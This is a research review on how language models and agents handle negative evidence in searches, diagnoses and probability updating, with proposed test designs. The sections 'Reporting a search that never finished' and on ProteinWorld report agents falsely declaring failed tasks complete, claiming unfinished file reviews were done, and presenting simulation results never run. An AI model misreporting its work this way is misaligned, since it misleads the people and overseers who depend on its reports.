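Models tend to underestimate how much they still have to find out. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* gave models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, logic problems with necessary facts missing. The models wrongly judged only 0.6% of the problems to be complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the right set of facts in more than 40% of those problems, or in more than 20% of the problems with three facts missing.

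The models then often stopped asking before they had enough information. A poor first question mattered less. When only the second question was useful, 12 of the 14 models got enough information nearly as often as when they began well, with a gap of at most 5 percentage points. Continuing to ask mattered more as the number of missing facts grew.

In Twenty Questions, models whose questions had similar expected information gain still differed substantially in how often they found the target. When several models read the same finished dialogue, the stronger ones named the target more often. Since they all saw the same questions and answers, the difference must come from how they used the answers.

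Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, measured the gain from each question in a game with 40 possible cities, which carry 5.32 bits. The model had 30 turns to find the right city. These are results from games in which it couldn't see the list of cities:

| Model | Reasoning | Games won | Bits per question | Total bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
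| Qwen3-8B | yes | 94% | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 8% | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-30B | yes | 93% | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 10% | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 81% | 0.35 | 5.21 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B gained all but 0.37 bits of the information needed to identify the city, on average, which left little more than one possible city. It still lost 92% of its games. Its questions were poor, but by the end the answers had nearly identified the city, and the model failed to name it. Another copy of Qwen3-8B decided which cities each answer ruled out, so some of the measured gain may reflect that copy's mistakes. When the models could see which cities remained, they all won every game, except for Qwen3-8B without reasoning, which won 77%.

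Pedrozo and colleagues also extracted the questions that the two reasoning models had considered and rejected. The models asked the best question they had thought of on only 19 to 36% of turns. This figure probably understates how well they chose, because the study scored each question by the information it would have gained given the true city, which the models didn't know. The best questions averaged up to 1.4 bits, but a yes-or-no question can be expected to gain at most 1 bit. Some of them must therefore have been narrow guesses that would have been lucky, and it was sensible to reject those.

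### Searching the same place again

Repeating a failed search makes sense if the search can miss its target and the misses are independent. In many tests of agents, though, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so repeating it provides no new evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1). *Align While Search* (2025) points out, for example, that in a household search the objects stay where they are and only the agent's belief changes.

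Agents often repeat the same actions. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated when the agent took an action for at least the third time in the same situation. This happened in 44 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and 30 of those 44 tasks failed. Repeated steps made up 1,429 of the 3,000 steps in the failed tasks. Repetition also leaves fewer moves for trying something new. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), failed attempts to move a part of a mechanical puzzle left the puzzle unchanged, and the model tried the same sequences again and often ran out of moves.

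How often models go in circles, and how often they recover, varies with the model and the difficulty of the task. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) had models travel from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. On easy routes, Gemini 3 Pro went in circles in 13% of tasks and recovered in 62% of those. On medium routes, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B each went in circles in 73% of tasks, but Kimi recovered in 29% of those and Llama in 17%. In *TIDE* (2026), loops made up 32% of the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct's behaviour in a game about crossing a frozen lake.

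A count of repeated calls doesn't show whether the agent held a wrong belief or failed to act on a right one. *DeLoop* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. A program refused any repeated tool call and returned the earlier result instead, so the model saw that result again. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the program. Forgetting the result can't be the whole explanation, because showing it again didn't lower the rate.

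Some agents give up instead. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared two unnamed models. One made an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs. The other did so in 12.4%, and more often gave up. The first model sometimes announced that it was giving up and then carried on repeating itself. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a model trying to speed up programs tended to stop too early, either after several failed attempts or after one large success.

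### Holding on to the first suspect

Debugging is similar to the payment crash example, and current models still have trouble with it. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 real bugs from 11 large distributed systems and asked them to identify the lines responsible, using the bug report and the code. GPT-6 Astra did best of the models tested, which included Claude Opus 5.5. It found 86.1% of the files containing the cause but only 72.6% of the faulty blocks of code.

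Jiang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that agents often adopted a plausible explanation early and rarely recovered if they had started in the wrong part of the code. They call this tunnel vision. The gap between files and blocks doesn't measure it, since an agent can open the right file and misread it. Tunnel vision could arise because the agent gives its first explanation too high a probability or because it never thinks of the right one, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

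*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tried to count such errors. The researchers asked six older open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Command R+ 104B, to trace simulated faults in cloud services, and had GPT-5 label the reasoning errors in 3,073 transcripts. Three of the labels were settling on one hypothesis too soon, repeating steps without progress, and keeping a claim that later evidence contradicted. Each was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in the share of correct diagnoses. The errors may not have caused all of that drop, because a hard case can lead to both a stalled search and a wrong answer.

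### Diagnosing too soon, or never

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates what a model believes from how it acts. The researchers turned 1,050 published medical cases into sequences of about 26 observations each. After every observation, the model either waited or chose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other models had marked the point at which the evidence left only one diagnosis possible. At each turn, the researchers also read the model's probabilities for all ten diagnoses from a copy of the conversation, so as not to disturb the original.

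Some models answered far too soon. Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1% of cases, and only 10.9% of its answers were right. Its confidence was off by 65 percentage points on average, so it answered early because it was badly overconfident. All seven models tested with and without reasoning answered early more often with it. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate of early answers from 37% to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. Blocking early answers raised accuracy in the affected cases by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model.

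Other models waited too long to answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never answered in 39.3% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 never answered in 59.8%, although about 85% of the answers Claude did give were right. Among cases still unanswered when the evidence became sufficient, the models whose probabilities the researchers could read gave the right diagnosis an average probability between 0.70 and 0.86. DeepSeek was one of these models, so it seems to have had the right belief but not acted on it. The researchers could not read Claude's probabilities, so it is unclear whether the same is true of Claude.

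Feng and colleagues also count an answer as late if it comes after the evidence is sufficient. Under the stopping rule, such an answer isn't late, because the case continues whether or not the model is sure, and the test penalizes only a model that never answers. Their results on order are harder to explain away. Shuffling the observations before the decisive one changed the outcome in 29 to 53% of cases, even though the probabilities at the decisive point were almost the same in both orders.

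*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) likewise found that in psychiatric cases, diagnoses made after gathering sufficient information were more accurate than earlier ones. Models also answer when no correct answer is available. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions, and five leading models still chose a wrong option for 55 to 81% of them.

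Searching the web for something that does not exist should be the clearest test of how a model handles negative evidence, but few studies measure this directly. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test in which agents compile complete lists from many websites, notes that agents must distinguish "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives credit on an unanswerable question only if the model stops and calls it unanswerable, not if it keeps searching or hedges. Because this method grades only the final response, it can't show whether the model's belief that an answer exists fell as its searches failed. A direct test would record both that probability and the model's next action after each failure, and would state the penalty for another search.

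### Reporting a search that never finished

Many agents end a failed task by reporting success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that signal when they are done did this in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models. Reasoning did not prevent this, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate on a second set of tasks, at 79%.

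Sometimes an agent stops because it has been misled. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an online purchase. The experimenters forged a reply that reported success, and the model stopped without checking the order. It wrongly believed the return had succeeded, and stopping was consistent with that belief. Across these altered tasks, four of six agents declared at least 99% of their runs complete, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of their runs complete, but 55% and 58% of those runs, respectively, had failed.

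Other reports by agents contradict the record of what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) asked agents to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent ended by explicitly claiming that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files.

An unfinished review also misleads anyone who believes it was complete. Suppose a fault has a 0.5 chance of being in a folder, and an agent that would recognise it on sight reads half of the files and finds nothing. The chance that the fault is in the folder is now 1/3. A colleague or another agent who believes the review was complete will put the chance at zero and have no reason to open the other half.

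## Telling a reasoning failure from a framing effect

After one empty drawer, the probability that the letter is in the desk is 7/9, or about 78%. A model that answers 80% may have ignored the empty drawer, which would be a failure of reasoning. It may have taken the question to be about how often the assistant puts letters in the desk, in which case 80% is correct. Or it may have reached 78% and rounded.

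One answer isn't enough to tell a reasoning failure from a framing effect, but experimenters can keep the evidence and the correct answer fixed, change one other thing, and check whether the model's answer changes. Xu and colleagues added irrelevant comments to a series of results, Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's first answer, and Akke and colleagues replaced the names of chemicals with labels. If an error appears in only one version, the difference between versions probably contributes to it. If the same error appears in every version, the wording is less likely to be the cause.

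### Ten drawers, two of them locked

Falk and colleagues ran experiments on people that are a good model for this method. They wrote two problems with the same mathematical structure, the desk problem and one about a tourist who arrives at a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. and decides to wait until midnight. At that hour, 60% of the city's routes are still running, and a bus that is running is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. Each interval without a bus corresponds to an empty drawer. The probability that a bus will come by midnight falls from 0.60 to 0.56 after one interval, 0.43 after three and 0.20 after five.

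Each of 61 students answered one problem about searching a desk for a letter and one about waiting for a bus. One problem asked about the whole search (whether the letter was in the desk, or whether the bus would come by midnight), and the other asked only about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Students gave numbers for one problem and, for the other, said only whether the probability had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Thirty-five judged that the overall chance had fallen and 27 that the chance for the next step had risen, but only 12 gave both answers. No student who gave numbers got all three right.

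Most of the wrong answers followed simple rules. These are the answers that each rule gives for the desk after one, four and seven empty drawers:

| Rule | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.78, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.17, 0.33 |
| The desk keeps its 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.11, 0.20, 0.80 |
| Each drawer keeps its 0.10 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
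| The letter is certainly in the desk | 1, 1, 1 | 0.14, 0.25, 1 |

Of the 122 answers, 43 kept the overall probability constant and 38 kept the probability of each drawer or interval constant. Another common mistake was to answer 50%, reasoning that the letter would either be there or not.

The students' explanations suggest that many had misread the question. Some treated the 80% as a fixed property of the desk. One compared the search to a lottery, in which earlier losses don't affect the next ticket. All of the students had learned some statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they had applied the lesson that coin flips are independent to a search in which earlier failures are informative.

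The rules also show why an experimenter should ask for both the probability that the letter is in the desk and the probability that it is in the next drawer. A student who keeps each drawer at 0.10 will say after four empty drawers that the letter is in the desk with probability 0.40. That drop is 2.6 times as large as it should be on the log-odds scale, so the student seems to overreact. But the same student's answer about the next drawer stays at 0.10, which looks like extreme conservatism.

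Another student, not among the 61, solved both problems by imagining ten equally likely places, two of them outside the desk. Falk and colleagues turned this idea into a new version of the problem. The desk has ten drawers, and the letter is equally likely to be in any of them, but drawers 9 and 10 are locked. The correct answers are the same as before.

Of 54 new participants, 18 got this version completely right. They then answered the original bus problem, and none of them solved it. In a second group of 109, 67% gave correct numbers for the next drawer and 44% for the unlocked drawers as a whole. None of them solved the bus problem either.

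The improvement on the desk problem is too large to be luck. Only about 30 of the first 61 students had to give numbers for the desk. If a third of them had been able to solve it, the chance that none would have done so is less than 1 in 100,000. Many people can therefore do the arithmetic, and something about the original wording stops them.

But this isn't purely a framing effect. The locked drawers provide part of the solution, because they turn an abstract 20% into two places that stay on the list while the others are ruled out. People who had just solved the problem with this help didn't take the same step on their own in the bus stop problem. They could update over a set of equally likely places when it was shown to them, but they couldn't construct the set themselves.

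Falk and colleagues suggest that the transfer failed because nothing in the bus story corresponds to a locked drawer. In an equivalent story, the bus would be certain to come between 11:30 and 12:20, but the tourist would give up at midnight. They didn't test this version. If people solved it, the obstacle would be the missing 40%, not the change of story.

Some errors persist however the problem is worded. Teigen and Keren (2007) tested 16 versions of another bus problem. A bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. The bus either left early or is running late, so his chance of catching it is 50%. Most people answered 10% or 90%.

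### The same evidence in a different conversation

Samanta and colleagues made several comparisons of this kind with their seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. In the coin task, they presented the same flips in a single prompt or one per message. Both versions gave the running totals, but the format still changed the smaller models' estimates. The difference between formats shrank as model size increased.

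The gap was largest for Qwen 2.5 3B, so the researchers varied how many flips each message contained. The table shows this model's average error.

| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.264 | 0.182 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.215 | 0.182 |

The error doesn't rise steadily with the number of messages, since 50 flips per message produced a larger error than either 25 or 100. Samanta and colleagues therefore attribute it to how short items are packed into messages, not to having many turns. They saw no such effect when each message contained a longer, self-contained item. Even so, an experimenter who tested this model only with one flip per message would have found an error of about 0.11 and blamed the model's reasoning, although the error disappears with ten flips per message. An agent that gets a long series of one-line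 failure messages is in a similar situation to the model given one flip at a time.

The researchers next compared observing a conversation with taking part in it. The evidence came from 100 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In the observing version, the model received the facts one at a time, with a scripted "Noted." in place of its own replies. In the participating version, a second model played the poster, and the tested model talked to it as an adviser. After each fact, the researchers read the probability that the poster was at fault from the tested model's token probabilities.

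Models that took part gave the poster a lower probability of being at fault. The bias was strongest early, when the facts were still ambiguous, and the larger models reduced it as clearer evidence arrived. By the end, taking part had made the models less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster wasn't. These two effects largely cancelled for most models, so an average score across all the posts would have hidden the bias. The result for posters who were at fault comes from only 14 posts.

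It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from taking part in the conversation. The instructions told the observing model to judge the poster and the participating model to hold a conversation. The participating model also saw its own replies and the poster's phrasing. A cleaner test would keep the instructions the same and show the finished conversation to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's transcript.

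Taking part also made the five smaller models worse at judging the urgency of 100 medical cases, lowering the final probability they gave the correct urgency level by 0.05 to 0.17. It made no clear difference for Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3 70B.

Samanta and colleagues also varied how the poster spoke. A neutral poster gave only the facts, a conceding poster added self-blame, and a defending poster added grievances and excuses. When the researchers gave blameworthy and blameless posters equal weight, the error in the final verdict was about the same for all three styles. But for blameworthy posters alone, Llama 3 70B's average probability of fault was 0.36 with neutral wording, 0.41 with defending wording and 0.51 with conceding wording.

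The style affected the models' replies more clearly. The models talked posters who wrote in the conceding style out of blaming themselves in 6 to 20% of replies, compared with at most 5% for the other styles. All seven models date from 2024, and the gaps between formats mostly disappeared for the largest of them, so these results are weak evidence about newer models.

### Rearranging the evidence

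Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the results arrive in, as long as the order itself carries no information. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) explicitly limits its theory to evidence whose order is meant to be irrelevant. Searching the drawers of a desk meets this condition, but searching a log once before a server restart and once after it may not.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes an indirect test in which models saw a series of coin flips and then generated more. If a model treats the order of flips as irrelevant, its average prediction should be the same for the next flip as for one much later. This is the martingale property again, applied to data the model generates.

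After seeing 50 real coin flips, most of the models kept their average steady while generating 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The averages drifted more often when the models generated 100 flips. When the data were numbers scattered around a mean, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3 clearly failed even on short continuations, while GPT-3.5 passed the main test. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

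Falck and colleagues point out that small slips accumulate, which makes the test stricter than it may seem. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. A model may therefore fail because it is bad at generating random sequences, even if it would weigh real evidence correctly. A model that passes may still be affected by the order of the evidence, because the property being tested is necessary but not sufficient for order to have no effect.

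Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to ordinary questions by having Llama-3.1-8B answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Starting the context with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. A model that copies its earlier answers would also become stable, so the later stability isn't evidence of good reasoning.

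*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reordered real evidence in 3,059 questions, each with 3 to 60 passages, and averaged each model's predictions over several orders. Under the paper's scoring method, the averaged prediction can't do worse than a typical single order, and the size of the gain shows how much the order mattered. The gain was equivalent to raising the probability of each correct token by about 11% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only 1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

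*Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, the same observations in different orders. The Gaussian process always reached the same final state, which confirms that the observations themselves don't make the result depend on order, but the language model could reach different ones. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that models that had learned to imitate a Bayesian assistant did pass a reordering test.

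The best evidence on recent frontier models comes from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models ten experimental results related to a biological hypothesis and asked for the probability that it was true. One result strongly supported the hypothesis, and the other nine were neutral. The researchers put the strong result first, fourth, seventh or tenth and kept the others in the same order. They measured beliefs in decibans, where an increase of ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. The table shows how much higher the final belief was when the strong result came first.

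| Model | Reasons before answering | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | no | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | yes | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |

These effects are small. Starting from 50%, the largest would raise the probability to 54%, and Claude Opus 5's would lower it to 48%. However, an average near zero could result from larger shifts in opposite directions on different hypotheses. The experiment also moved only a single piece of positive evidence, so it doesn't show what happens in a run of failures.

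Accurate forecasts don't guarantee consistency. Igoe and colleagues also trained several versions of Qwen3 on the task, and the version with the most accurate forecasts had the largest order effect, at +1.01 decibans. Order may also affect a model's actions more than its beliefs. In Feng and colleagues' medical cases, shuffling the observations changed many outcomes but hardly changed the probabilities.

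### One fact stated two ways

The most direct test of framing for negative evidence is to state the same fact negatively and positively. A searcher who has opened the first four drawers of a desk can report "the letter is not in drawers 1 to 4" or "if the letter is in the desk, it is in drawers 5 to 8." Both statements rule out the same places, so they should lead to the same posterior.

Models often mishandle the word "not", which is good reason to expect a difference. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, answering "Madrid", for example, to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models' internal activity responds to a negation even when their answers don't reflect it. A model that misreads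 "not in drawers 1 to 4" will end up with a wrong posterior even if its updating is sound.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a question beginning "Is it not correct that" can encourage a model to agree with the person asking, so the benchmark also uses the more neutral pair "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

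Researchers have mostly studied how positive and negative wording affects decisions. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) describes a test in which a model gives advice after a prompt states either an "80% chance of success" or a "20% chance of not succeeding". *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models chose a safe option when the scenario described outcomes as gains or as losses. Some versions also offered cards with further information. The table shows how much less often models chose the safe option under loss wording, in percentage points.

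| Model | No cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |

More information greatly reduced the framing effect for most of the models, though not for GPT-4o-mini. But a change in a model's choices doesn't show that its beliefs changed, because talk of losses could make it more willing to take risks without changing the probabilities it assigns.

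Igoe and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs. They reversed the direction of a result that supported a hypothesis to make a matching result against it. They then compared the effect of showing a model both results with the sum of their separate effects. The average discrepancy was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The last figure corresponds to a factor of almost 6 in the odds.

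The two results are different facts, so this tests how models combine opposing evidence, not how they respond to wording. Some discrepancy may even be reasonable, because the results describe the same experiment except for the reversed effect, and a careful reader might suspect an error in one of them instead of counting both in full.

None of these studies presents the same search result both ways over many turns and measures the posterior. The language model experiments described so far also don't use the desk problem.

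### A test with the desk problem

The desk problem would suit language models well. It has an exact answer at every turn, the evidence is entirely negative, and the two probabilities should move in opposite directions. A complete test would start from one basic version and change a single feature at a time:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Likelihoods | Give the chance that the opened drawers are all empty if the letter is in the desk (1/2 after four drawers) and if it is elsewhere (1), or leave the model to work them out |
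| Story | A desk, a desk with two extra locked drawers, a late bus, or eight configuration files |
| Format | All results in one prompt, or one per turn |
| Order | Drawers opened from 1 to 8, or in random order |
| Wording | "Not in drawers 1 to 4", or "if it is in the desk, it is in drawers 5 to 8" |
| Question | In the desk, not in the desk, or in the next drawer |

The stories should all use the same numbers. Falk and colleagues' bus problem had a prior of 60% and six intervals, so people faced new numbers as well as a new story. The whole set should also be repeated with different numbers, because the original chapter is online with its answers and a model may have memorised them. Familiarity can also change framing effects. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that gpt-oss-120B's changed when the prompt named the classic experiment or used an unfamiliar story.

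Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence the other. The answers can then be checked against each other without a reference answer. Because the unopened drawers are equally likely, the probability for the desk must equal the number of unopened drawers times the probability for the next one. After four empty drawers, that is 4 × 1/6 = 2/3. A model can pass this check and still be wrong. For example, a student who applied the 0.10 rule to both questions would pass. A model that fails the check has interpreted the two questions differently or made an error in at least one of them.

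Tests also need changes that ought to affect the answer, because a model that always answered 80% would pass every test of wording and order. If the fourth drawer is stuck shut, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the belief should stay where it was after the third drawer. A model that lowers its estimate after every report of failure would lower it here too. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) uses matched pairs for a similar purpose, to test whether models consider how complete a source is when it doesn't mention something.

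The test also needs a simulated rational agent, a program that computes the exact posteriors and reports them in the same way as the models. Suppose the models answer in multiples of 5%, as is common for stated probabilities. For the desk, the program would then round its answers to 80% at the start, 80% after the first empty drawer and 75% after the second. Turn-by-turn scoring would make it appear to ignore the first drawer and overreact to the second by a factor of 1.9, even though its posteriors were exact. Any bias in the program's scores comes from the measurement, and experimenters should expect it in the models' scores too.

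Finally, each version needs enough runs. If a model's answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, experimenters need about 63 runs of each of two versions for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them at the usual 5% significance level. They should also report how often a model answers every version of a problem correctly. *FramingQA* (2026), a test of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, found that a model can have moderate average accuracy but almost no consistency across wordings.

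The pattern of errors would then point to a cause:

| Pattern | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| Wrong in the same way in every version, even with the likelihoods given | Combining the prior with the evidence |
| Right only when the prompt gives the likelihoods | Working out the likelihoods |
| Right only with the locked drawers | Representing "somewhere else" |
| Right in one prompt, wrong over many turns | Carrying evidence forward |
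| Wrong only when the report contains "not" | Reading the evidence |
| Right about the next drawer, always 80% for the desk | Interpreting the question |
| The simulated agent has the same error | Measurement |

A model may have several of these faults at once, and some patterns have more than one explanation. If a model succeeds only in the version with locked drawers, it could be unable to represent the missing 20% without them, as seems true of people, or it could have seen that version before. Changing the numbers would help show which. If a model does better in one prompt than over many turns, hiding its earlier answers would show whether it had lost track of the drawers or become attached to an estimate.

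### Whether sensitivity to wording is a failure of reasoning

One objection to this approach is that a framing effect is a failure of reasoning. A rational belief depends on the evidence, so a model that gives 67% for one description of the desk and 80% for another is wrong at least once. The two answers also expose the model to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. An agent doesn't control how its tools word their replies, so it gains little from an ability that appears only with the right wording.

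Whether an error comes from a reasoning failure or a framing effect matters because the cause determines the remedy. If a model reasons well from one format and badly from another, a developer can convert every tool's output to the better format. Converting the output won't help a model that makes the same error in every format.

Wording often carries information, so a model may be right to respond to it. Suppose a colleague who has searched the whole log says "the log is clean" 60% of the time, while one who has only skimmed it says so 30% of the time. The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a full search, and it should count for more than a vaguer report such as "I didn't see anything".

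The same issue arises in one of Samanta and colleagues' cases, in which a brewery worker has been taking damaged cans home despite an explicit ban. In the conceding version, the worker says, "I know it's not right." The researchers assume that the style of speech has no bearing on who was at fault. But admitting to knowingly breaking a rule is arguably evidence of fault, so the higher probability of fault that Llama 3 70B assigns to conceding posters may be partly justified.

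Experimenters can deal with this by choosing the wording or order at random and telling the model they did so. The choice then carries no information about the letter, so a model that still gives different answers has made an error. Experimenters also need to check that both versions report the same evidence. "No matches" and "no matches in 3 of 40 files" could describe the same failed search, but only the second shows that the search missed most of the files, so a model should treat them differently.

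## What reasoning, code, training and external records change

When an error appears in every version of a test, rewording the prompt can't fix it, but developers can let the model reason or run code, train it further, or keep its beliefs in a record outside the model. Each of these fixes only some steps of updating. For example, code multiplies likelihoods correctly, but the result will still be unreliable if the likelihoods are wrong.

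### Reasoning and code

Filbry and colleagues tested reasoning and code in Twenty Questions and in ProteinWorld. Their version of Twenty Questions had 40 target animals, and the model had to propose candidates itself. After each answer, the model gave the probability that each candidate fitted all the answers so far. The reference probability was calculated from the model's own likelihoods for the separate answers. For example, if a model gives each of ten answers a 0.9 chance of being true of an otter, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A model that judges all ten together and gives 0.9 has failed to combine the uncertainty in the separate answers.

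In ProteinWorld, the model can run up to six experiments to identify one of eight invented proteins. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior. In the hard version, the proteins' properties depend on one another and the measurements are noisy, so a program estimates the posterior by random simulation.

Five open models answered without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two sizes of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6 35B (April 2026). All differed greatly from the reference within a few results. By the end, the average probability they assigned to the right answer was more than 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models ended up assigning the right answer a probability close to zero.

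One small example in the simple world shows what went wrong. Four proteins started out equally likely, and a single measurement practically eliminated two of them. Of the remaining two, it favoured Xylocorein over Nebulase by 29 to 1, so the correct probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B correctly ruled out two proteins but gave Xylocorein and Nebulase 0.643 and 0.357, as if the evidence favoured Xylocorein by only 1.8 to 1. On the log-odds scale, it moved about a sixth as far as it should have. With reasoning, the model wrote out the calculation and got the exact answer.

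With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior in the simple world, however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian agent throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers cut short when the model ran out of space to reason. The models also rechecked correct answers for thousands of tokens, which would take a lot of compute in an agent that updates after every step.

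The gains in Twenty Questions were smaller. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. Part of the improvement could come from the measurement, because Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with reasoning. In ProteinWorld, all the models stated their probabilities.

Reasoning was not enough in the hard world. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in a small example. Its last row gives the total variation distance, which is the share of probability in the wrong place.

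| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with instructions not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Distance from the reference | – | 2% | 59% | 42% |

According to the reasoning summary from Google's interface, Gemini set up the problem correctly, recognised that it needed a simulation, and then reported results as if it had run one, though it had no way to do so. When the prompt told it not to simulate, it reasoned from typical values and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. With a Python tool, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein. Across all the hard worlds, it did as well as the Bayesian agent when it could use code. Not every model invents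 a simulation. Gemma 4 31B noticed that it had no code tool and went straight to an approximation.

These results come from favourable conditions. The prompt gave the model the prior and the information needed to work out every likelihood. It also repeated all the results so far each time, so the model could start afresh instead of adjusting an old estimate. An agent tracing the payment crash has to come up with the likelihoods itself. In Dan's robot experiment, even Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 usually missed the true cause until they had a table of what each hypothesis predicted. Code could help there too if the agent can run the system under each hypothesis and build the table.

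### Right beliefs and right decisions

Reasoning can also repair the step from a belief to an action. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the two kinds of error by asking for a probability and a decision in separate prompts. They gave each decision explicit costs, and they split the avoidable loss into two parts:

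total loss = loss from acting on the stated belief + further loss from the action actually chosen.

Suppose an agent should restart a server if the probability of a fault is above 0.7, and the correct probability is 0.8. If the agent states 0.6 and leaves the server alone, its belief caused the loss. If it states 0.8 and still leaves the server alone, its decision caused the loss. If it states 0.6 but restarts the server, the second term is negative and cancels the first, so a test that scored only actions would miss the wrong belief.

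The models saw a table of past cases and had to judge a new one. In the simplest versions, with at most one feature per case, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that led to losses when they reasoned. With five features, Gemini and Claude made such errors, mostly in their beliefs. Some of these may reflect a reasonable disagreement about the rule behind the data. The reference was based only on the number of active features, and the losses shrank when Sun and colleagues used one that also took into account which features were active.

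Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had trouble with the decisions too. Even when the prompt stated the probability, it chose the action that the probability implied in only 87 to 90% of cases. With a medium amount of reasoning, it did so reliably.

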